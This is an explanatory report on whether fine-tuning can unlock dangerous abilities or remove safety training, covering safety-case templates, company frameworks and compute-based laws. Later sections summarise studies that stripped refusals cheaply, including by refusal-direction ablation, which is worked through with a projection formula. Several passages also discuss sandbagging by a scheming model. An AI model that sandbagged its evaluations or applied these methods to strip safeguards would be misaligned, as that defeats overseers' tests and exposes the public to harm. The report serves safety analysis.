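# What Fine-Tuning Can Unlock or Undo: Two Claims in AI Safety Arguments

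## Fine-tuning and the two claims made about it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a comparatively small amount of data or reward. Companies use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and their customers use it to fit a model to their own documents and tasks. Anyone who holds a copy of a model can also use it to change behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Many arguments that a model is safe assume that a modest amount of fine-tuning cannot give it a dangerous ability, or cannot remove its safety training. Both assumptions are about what someone else could do later, perhaps with a copy the developer no longer controls.

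### Making a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, a program starts with random weights and goes through an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse anything.

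Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, often release the finished weights and little else. The Allen Institute for AI also published the data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, programming and question answering, and then on long documents. The developers trained the model to answer users only after these stages. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, including about 47 days for the base model.

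The later stages use far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 family's training after the base model at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two parts of this later training contain 2.1 million worked examples and 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Developers do not all run the same stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before the training on answer pairs, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning with no worked examples.

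Safety training belongs to this later and smaller part. The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. Other people may then fine-tune the model again, using the same process as the developer. A program adjusts the same weights by the same kind of rule, but towards a different target.

### What goes in and what changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses a set of prompts, each paired with the answer the trainer wants. For each example, the program computes how probable the model makes that answer, token by token, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which only about 1,000 curated examples turned a base model into a capable follower of instructions. They also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer. In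 a 32-billion-parameter model from the previous Olmo generation, most of the network changed little by one measure of similarity between the two versions (1 means identical structure), which stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model produces its own attempts, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt therefore provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the total for a training run on mathematics problems. With about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each, and one bit per attempt for right or wrong, the run provides about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A worked example, by contrast, provides information with every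 token of the answer.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weight matrix W as it is and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Here W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training touches only A and B, so it sets r × (d + k) numbers where full fine-tuning would set d × k. (LoRA's B is a matrix and has nothing to do with the budget B below.)

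Full fine-tuning of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix adjusts a million numbers. LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 1,000 in B and 1,000 in A, or 0.2 per cent as many. This percentage falls as the matrix grows. At the width of 12,288 that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, a square matrix holds about 151 million numbers, and rank-1 LoRA trains 24,576 numbers in B and A. For the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trained parameters at rank 1. In one GPT-3 set-up, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores the result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

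LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning but is often effective enough that a safety argument should not discount it. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods produce weight matrices with different structures, so a test with one method is incomplete evidence about the other.

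### The two claims

Let M be the model as released, and let p be a fine-tuning procedure: the choice of data, method, length of training and everything else the person decides. Write p(M) for the model that results. The attack budget B is the data, compute, money and skill that the claim allows this person. The two claims are then:

- **Ability claim.** For every procedure p within B, the score of p(M) on a hazardous task is at most T.
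- **Refusal claim.** For every procedure p within B, p(M) refuses harmful requests at a rate of at least R.

A developer might claim that nobody with $10,000 and a month of an engineer's time could raise the model's score above 20 per cent on some test of dangerous skill, or lower its refusal rate below 95 per cent. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can rely heavily on such claims.

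The closest published precedent is *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). It defines a threshold of acceptable harmfulness, which the defender sets, and calls a model strongly resistant if no number of harmful training steps takes it past that threshold. A model is weakly resistant if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. The definition covers both training towards a new harmful task and undoing existing safeguards, which the two claims here cover between them. But it quantifies only over the steps of supervised fine-tuning, with a separate condition for harmful data the defender has not seen. "Every procedure within B" is broader because it also includes reinforcement learning and direct editing of weights.

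The thresholds need as much care as the quantifier. *Immunization* gives two possible thresholds for a defence. After an attack, the guarded model must be either no more harmful than it was before, or less harmful than an undefended model would be after an attack. The paper expresses doubt that meeting the second threshold should count as a defence. A low refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that training has reduced to producing gibberish doesn't refuse requests but is useless to everyone. A tester therefore has to check that the fine-tuned model is still useful before counting a low refusal rate as a success for the attacker.

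### One success against any number of failures

Because both claims contain the words "for every", a single counterexample can refute either one. The ability claim is false if the score exceeds T after at least one procedure within B. Finding such a procedure refutes the claim, provided the result repeats and isn't due to a lucky draw of test questions, while a failed attempt rules out only the procedure that was tried.

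Computer security researchers have long known about this asymmetry. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Popper and Lakatos and concludes that security claims have to advance by counterexample, as people break a claim, repair it, and then try to break the repaired version. For AI models, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out a model's best performance. A model that failed a task might succeed after more fine-tuning.

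Failed attempts still provide some evidence. If a tester draws 300 procedures at random from all those within the budget and every one fails, a standard statistical rule lets the tester be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of procedures succeed. But an attacker needs only one procedure from the remaining 1 per cent, and can find it by searching and reading what others have published rather than drawing at random. The strength of the evidence therefore depends much more on how varied and competent the attempts were than on how many there were. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that safeguards which look robust against some forms of tampering fail against others. Hossain (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that current defences largely fail once testers vary the settings of each attack. *What Lies Beyond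 Perception* (2026) gives the general rule: a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to get the model to do it.

A mathematical proof would avoid the asymmetry because it could cover all procedures at once. *Immunization* recommends looking for such guarantees, for example a lower bound on the number of examples an attacker needs to undo a defence.

### Why the claims need a budget

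With B at zero, both claims are just ordinary test results for the released model. With B unlimited, the ability claim is false for any ability that some trainable model could have, because the attacker can overwrite every weight and so train a new model that keeps at most the original's architecture. The refusal claim also fails, because the new model need never have had any safety training. Casper and colleagues make the practical point that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make the work burdensome.

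Researchers who build defences therefore assume a limit on the attacker's spending. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an adversary who will not spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because anyone who did could train a model without safeguards anyway. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of that limit for one mid-sized model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the research behind the training recipe, but the recipe is now public. They later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same rate, or 8 per cent of the first sum. An attack is informative about fine-tuning only if its budget is well below the price of a new model, and both amounts would be higher for the largest commercial models.

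For each model and threshold, there is a smallest budget, B*, between the two extremes that is enough to break the ability claim. The claim is true for budgets below B* and false at B* and above. The same asymmetry applies to these dollar budgets, because a successful attack shows that B* is no higher than what the attack cost, while a failed attack gives no lower bound on B*.

Dollars are only one possible unit. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute and effort, and the choice of unit can change how a result looks. They estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands them may be less robust than the step count suggests. They consider it unclear whether obtaining suitable training data is a real obstacle. Skill is the hardest component to specify, because a published method lowers the skill everyone else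 needs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that studies in this field differ so much in their measures and their assumptions about the attacker that their results easily become impossible to compare. Claims that give T or R without B are hard to compare for the same reason.

### Downloaded weights, stolen weights and paid services

How much an attacker can do with a given budget depends on how he gets access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, they are free, and he can spend the whole budget on changing them. He can use any method, switch off any filter that comes with the model, and try as often as he likes without anyone watching. The developer also cannot take the release back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in 2025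 after an update made it sycophantic, but it could not do the same to the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

*Immunization* puts theft in the same category as open release, since a thief with the weights has the same technical freedom. A thief uses some money and skill on the break-in, but anyone who can steal weights from a well-guarded company probably has plenty left for fine-tuning, so a claim about stolen weights should assume a capable attacker. A claim about openly released weights should too, because anyone who might have stolen the weights can also download them. Assuming a smaller budget for open release makes sense only if the developer states explicitly that the claim excludes well-funded attackers.

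With a paid fine-tuning service, the weights stay on the company's machines. The customer uploads examples, pays by the amount of training text, and gets access to the adjusted model. The company chooses the training method and can inspect the examples, refuse a customer, and monitor the finished model's output. So "every procedure within B" covers a much smaller set here, only the procedures that the service offers and that pass the company's checks. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem, and several of the successful attacks they cite went through services of this kind. A company can also change its checks after an attack, so this is the only one of the three situations in which a refuted claim can become true again for the same model.

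### Elicitation and teaching

Two colleagues take a Portuguese test and get the same score, each handing in a nearly blank page. One spoke the language with her grandmother until she was ten but hasn't used it in thirty years. The other has never heard it. After two weeks in Lisbon, the first is holding conversations because the trip brought back what she already knew, while the second, who had to start from nothing, can order coffee.

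Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has, or teach it an ability or knowledge it did not have. Philosophers and evaluators similarly distinguish competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Tests record performance, so a low score may mean that the ability is absent, that it is latent and very little training or the right prompt would bring it out, or that the model's safety training led it to refuse the questions.

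For the ability claim, it matters a great deal whether the ability is latent or absent. If it is latent, B* may be a few dollars, and the reassuring score reflects little more than the format of the test. If it is absent, the attacker has to find or produce data containing the missing knowledge and pay for enough training for the model to learn it. Developers have good commercial reasons to build models with latent abilities. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, write that they built their base model so that later training could easily elicit skills such as reasoning and tool use.

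Researchers still dispute how much of fine-tuning is elicitation. Zhao and colleagues say the dominant view is that supervised fine-tuning mainly elicits what the model learned in pretraining. The success of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples supports this view, since so few examples can hardly contain a general skill. But Zhao and colleagues also hold that fine-tuning encodes new information the same way pretraining does, by updating weights, and differs in the amount of data. If that is right, no difference in mechanism separates eliciting abilities from teaching them, and a single run can do some of each. Whether a run mostly did one or the other is then a matter of quantity, which researchers have begun to measure in bits.

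## Where the claims stand in safety arguments and rules

A developer who cites a low test score as a reason to release a model is relying on the ability claim, usually without writing it down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states the argument in full, with attacks on computer systems as the harm. It is a template for developers to fill in and does not argue that any particular model is safe. The template argues from inability, defined as the system being incapable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers of current systems already rely on it, openly or not.

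### From a broad claim to a test score

The template uses a notation from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. An argument either splits a broad claim into narrower ones or replaces it with a similar, testable claim. A side-claim accompanies the argument and states what must be true for that step to work. A defeater is a reason the step could fail, written into the case so that readers can see it.

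The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into known and novel kinds of attack. For the known kinds, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In their worked example, the model might let someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

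Nobody can run such a test on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. The side-claim is that a model that fails the exercises would also fail to help in the real case. One defeater is commercial pressure, which could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

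The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. The model may work alone or with hints from an evaluator, or volunteers may attempt the tasks with a chatbot's help. Together, these substitutions replace the claim about national infrastructure with a claim that the model scored below a certain mark on a certain set of exercises, which the developer can check directly.

### Where fine-tuning enters

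The low score supports the top-level claim only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues make this a side-claim, which they say could be false if the testers didn't try hard enough or if the model deliberately did badly (known as sandbagging).

Fine-tuning provides evidence against both. The effort required of testers depends on the attacker in the risk model. If the attacker is unskilled, limited effort may be enough. If the attacker is sophisticated, testers should give the model tools, build software that lets it work in steps, and fine-tune it on relevant data, repeating the process until further rounds bring little improvement. This standard is the template's equivalent of the attack budget B, although it contains no figure for money, compute or data. Against sandbagging, Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not get round fine-tuning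 without a sudden and significant jump in its abilities.

They also list reasons why the fine-tuning evidence could mislead. A government might have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. The worked solutions might suit the model so badly that it fails to learn from them, even though it could have succeeded with a strategy the testers never thought of. The training might also fail to converge or to carry over to new cases. They address the data problem by setting the pass mark conservatively.

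A little notation shows how much work the conservative mark has to do. Let s be the best score the testers obtained, and let g(B) be the number of points that the best procedure within the attacker's budget would add to it. The ability claim is true if

s + g(B) ≤ T

The testers know s and have chosen T, but they don't know g(B). If T is 20 per cent and s is 3 per cent, the claim holds for any gain of up to 17 points, so a rough estimate of g(B) may be enough. If s is 17 per cent, a gain of 4 points refutes the claim.

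The UK's AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the template, likewise says in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post that accompanied the paper, that confidence in an inability argument should decrease as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests measure the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. The institute considers the template a good argument for systems of low enough ability, but expects developers of more capable systems to need additional arguments, for example about safeguards.

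### Premises without support

The template also needs the premise that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence. They also assume, without evidence, that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only things to check about the proxy tasks.

The premise about underestimates is the weak point for fine-tuning. Insufficient effort and sandbagging are both failures to bring out an ability the model already has. Neither covers an attacker who teaches the model a new ability after release. Even perfect elicitation on release day would not have revealed that ability. The defeater about private data comes closest to this case, but the template presents it as a limit on elicitation.

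Safety engineers have criticised this way of building a case more generally. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template cites evidence for its claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. The evidence is monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Writing out the missing argument would have shown that it depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, and that monitoring may not catch harm from its downstream use in time.

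Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases rely on the developer having found nothing wrong with a system at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. They mention changes to pretraining that limit knowledge of chemical and biological weapons as an example of a decision an AI developer could cite. Such evidence would be relevant to whether an ability is latent or absent.

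The criticism is somewhat hard on Goemans and colleagues, who present their work as a proof of concept and label their assumptions so that anyone can challenge them. But a developer who fills in their template without supporting those assumptions has not established the ability claim.

### What changes when someone else has the weights

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four categories, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber could be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or free and able to steal but firmly committed to the law (trustworthiness). Or the owner could take a security manager's word that the diamond is safe, which corresponds to relying on a credible AI adviser (deference).

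Fine-tuning appears in three of the six premises of their inability argument. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning must be a reliable way to bring out the relevant abilities. The model must also keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. This last premise covers teaching the model new abilities as well as eliciting existing ones, so it fills part of the gap in the cyber template.

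Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the current gold standard for this purpose. If reinforcement learning fails to bring out an ability, they consider that weaker evidence of inability, because reinforcement learning only strengthens successful behaviour the model already produces. But they write that the assumptions behind supervised fine-tuning are "currently not well understood". The data may be too scarce or too uniform, the optimisation may fail, or a sufficiently advanced model may resist the training.

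To support the premise about later modification, they suggest that the developer either keep testing the model after release or forecast how its abilities will grow and leave a wide margin. Continued testing requires secure weights, because the developer must be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has only the second option.

Control and trustworthiness arguments both assume that the weights are secure. A safeguard argument, which says that refusals, filters or monitoring prevent a capable model from causing harm, draws on both categories. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, but the refusals are trained into the weights. Against that person, the safeguard argument therefore depends entirely on the refusal claim. If that claim is also false, the developer can only argue that the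 model is unable to cause the harm, which requires the ability claim.

When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the filters and monitoring stay in place, and a low refusal rate is less serious. The developer then has to justify its assumptions about customers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of assuming that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

The AI Security Institute expects that a safeguard argument will usually include some claim of inability, such as that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. But Clymer and colleagues expect arguments that rest on inability alone to stop working as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list.

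This has begun to happen in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this in September. Developers can't make an inability argument for such a model in cybersecurity, so its safety there depends on safeguards and on nobody else getting the weights.

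### What the companies' frameworks require

Leading AI companies have published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set how much fine-tuning evidence a company must collect before it makes the ability claim.

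OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit. It says capability tests should approximate what the attacker in the threat model could extract. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, creating a separate variant if necessary, so that testers don't mistake refusals for inability. How hard testers try to draw out capabilities should depend on the access people will have, for example "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b. The framework also treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

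An existing model can come back under review when OpenAI offers fine-tuning to customers or releases the weights, if that change means the earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The rule for OpenAI's own modifications is looser. When the company fine-tunes a model it has judged to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This rule is itself an ability claim about a class of procedures, and the framework offers no evidence for it.

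The framework doesn't specify how much data or compute testers should use. It also doesn't expressly require fine-tuning when the weights are to stay private, although a thief could steal them and fine-tune the model. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, but the framework requires those controls only for models that reach the High threshold. A model that would reach that threshold only after fine-tuning could therefore be neither tested with fine-tuning nor protected by those controls.

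These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Anthropic's earlier testing method included "using 1% of compute for elicitation" and a sixfold safety buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer.

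Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, mentions the old percentage and the general requirement that replaced it only in its changelog, and it does not require Anthropic to fine-tune a model when testing its abilities. The company must publish its evaluations and its reasoning about risk every three to six months. Under the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, developers of models that could help well-resourced teams develop novel chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophe, including with "stolen or modified model weights". The recommendations leave the choice of test to the developer, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting them on its own.

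Like the inability argument, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from what models can do without additional mitigations. In the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to repeat its early-warning evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Describing later revisions, Google DeepMind (2025) puts more weight on comprehensive analyses of a model's abilities, which build on those evaluations. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, called tracked capability levels.

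### Laws that count computing power

Several legislators have based their rules for people who modify someone else's model on computing power. The European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a general-purpose model to document it, among other duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, though this criterion is indicative. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

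California's SB 53, also from 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that person has used or intends to use, so someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little compute appears to fall outside the definition. Companies have adopted these definitions in their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the models that the Californian and European laws define.

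A common approximation shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from either line. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶, or 4.2 × 10¹⁷, operations. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is 2 million times as many.

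| Amount of training for the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One per cent of pretraining | 20 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| The Commission's one-third line | 667 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| California's line | 238 trillion | 10²⁶ |

A person could repeat the small run more than 600,000 times before reaching the European line. Under California's rule, the run raises the total from 8.4 × 10²³ to 8.4000042 × 10²³ operations. LoRA would reduce the run's operations by roughly another third, because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the original weights.

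A million tokens is a realistic amount, since about 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each can be enough to make a base model follow instructions. Developers' own later training can also fall below the line, as the extra reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 did when measured in chip-hours. The line rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about four times the operations used for the entire pretraining of the model in the table.

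There are still good reasons to use compute. A company can calculate it before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and hours. Measuring it requires no elicitation, and a model can't lower the figure by sandbagging. In pretraining, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a high threshold covers the few developers most likely to build something new and dangerous, and exempts the many businesses that fine-tune a model to sort invoices or answer customers. Anthropic likewise recommends that any system of outside review try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

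The one-third criterion determines who has a provider's duties, not whether a modification is safe. A modification below the threshold isn't necessarily harmless, because the compute it uses is a poor guide to how it affects refusals or latent abilities. In measured cases, removing refusals took far less compute than the threshold. Compute is a better guide when someone wants to teach a model a large body of new knowledge, which usually takes more data, but even that can require much less than a third of the compute used in pretraining.

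Some early company policies combined compute with a second trigger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's original policy, which called for testing models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Scheduled tests can catch progress that compute thresholds miss, but only for models the company still controls. If someone makes a small modification to downloaded weights, neither trigger will prompt a new test, so the original developer has to test for such modifications before releasing the weights.

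## How refusals are removed, and what changes inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals with an amount of training far below any legal threshold. In October 2023, researchers began publishing what this costs in dollars.

### What removal cost in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on a handful of harmful examples. They could access GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They then made 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and calculated the share that received the worst rating.

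The same month, *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported removing refusals from eight open-weight models made by five organisations. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) removed them from what was then the most capable open-weight model. In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) removed them from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

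| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Harmful requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | one GPU-hour | 0% → 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | unpublished | under $200 | 5% → 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | 6.8% → 94.9% |

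The last column mixes different measures, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals (744 of 783 requests before fine-tuning, 5 after), so any other answer counts as a success, however poor. Zhan and colleagues had an expert judge whether each of 59 answers was useful to someone with bad intentions.

Adding examples beyond the first hundred made little difference. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat, it answered 93 per cent of harmful questions after 50 examples, 99.5 per cent after 100 and all of them after 500. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the model's safety training, roughly a thousand times as many as were needed to undo that training. In the smaller Llama model that Qi and colleagues tested, ten examples and five weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3 to 50 per cent.

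The effect also spread well beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues tested their models only on kinds of question that the training had left out. They trained in English, but the altered Llama model also answered 98.5 per cent of harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. A fine-tuned model has therefore mostly stopped refusing, rather than just learned new harmful answers to recite.

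General ability hardly changed. None of Yang and colleagues' eight models lost more than one percentage point on average across six standard benchmarks, and one gained 2.6. Llama 2-Chat 70B went from 62 to 63 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 fell from 82.0 to 81.3 per cent on the same test and lost three points on a test of common sense.

Zhan and colleagues estimated that they spent $63 on fine-tuning, which had no public price for GPT-4 yet, and $135 on people to write the harmful requests. Most of the money went to writing these requests, which nobody has to do again once a suitable set of examples is in circulation.

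### From minutes of computing to a download

The computing became cheaper too. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Meta's next model, Llama 3 70B, in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and less than 50 cents, or half an hour on a free cloud service. By the same account, the job needed hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The $2.50 covers only the GPU, while the earlier $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model included making the training data, so the two figures don't show how far the cost of computing fell.

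More importantly for the attack budget, the result fits into a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can download and add to their own copies of the model. Only the first person has to know how to fine-tune.

The training data need not contain anything openly harmful either. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten examples with no explicitly harmful content could remove most refusals, and that fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets weakened them by accident. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, altered in a way that interferes with how a model begins a refusal. They also fine-tuned three commercial models on the complete dataset through the companies' services. Across the models, the share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell by about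 50 percentage points. On one set of requests, it fell from 94 to 34 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from nearly 100 to 43 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and from nearly 100 to 54 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This harmless data was clearly less effective than openly harmful data, which had brought the models of 2023 close to answering everything. Guo and colleagues also did not try to preserve the models' general usefulness, so their results are weaker evidence of a working attack than the earlier ones. They attribute the drop in the score to the alteration. They are right for Llama-3.1-8B on that set of requests, because training on the unaltered data lowered the score only to 88 per cent. On another set, however, the unaltered data accounted for most of the drop.

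By this time an attacker didn't need to fine-tune. The Financial Times tested a free program that edits the weights directly, and reported in May 2026 that it had removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The program's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

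Those figures come from someone promoting his own tool, but a separate count is consistent with them. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of 31 May 2026, found over 6,000 models altered by this kind of editing on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. Neither figure measures the number of users, and many uploads may be versions of the same few originals, but a person who wants a model without refusals can now choose one from a list.

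### One direction in the activations

The editing relies on a discovery about how models represent refusal. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these arrows for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found that one direction, from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, largely controls whether the model refuses.

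Erasing the component along this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The erasing is a projection. If x is the activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x·r)r

The product x·r measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and that r = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request produces x = (7, 6). Then

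x·r = 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9

x′ = (7, 6) − 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

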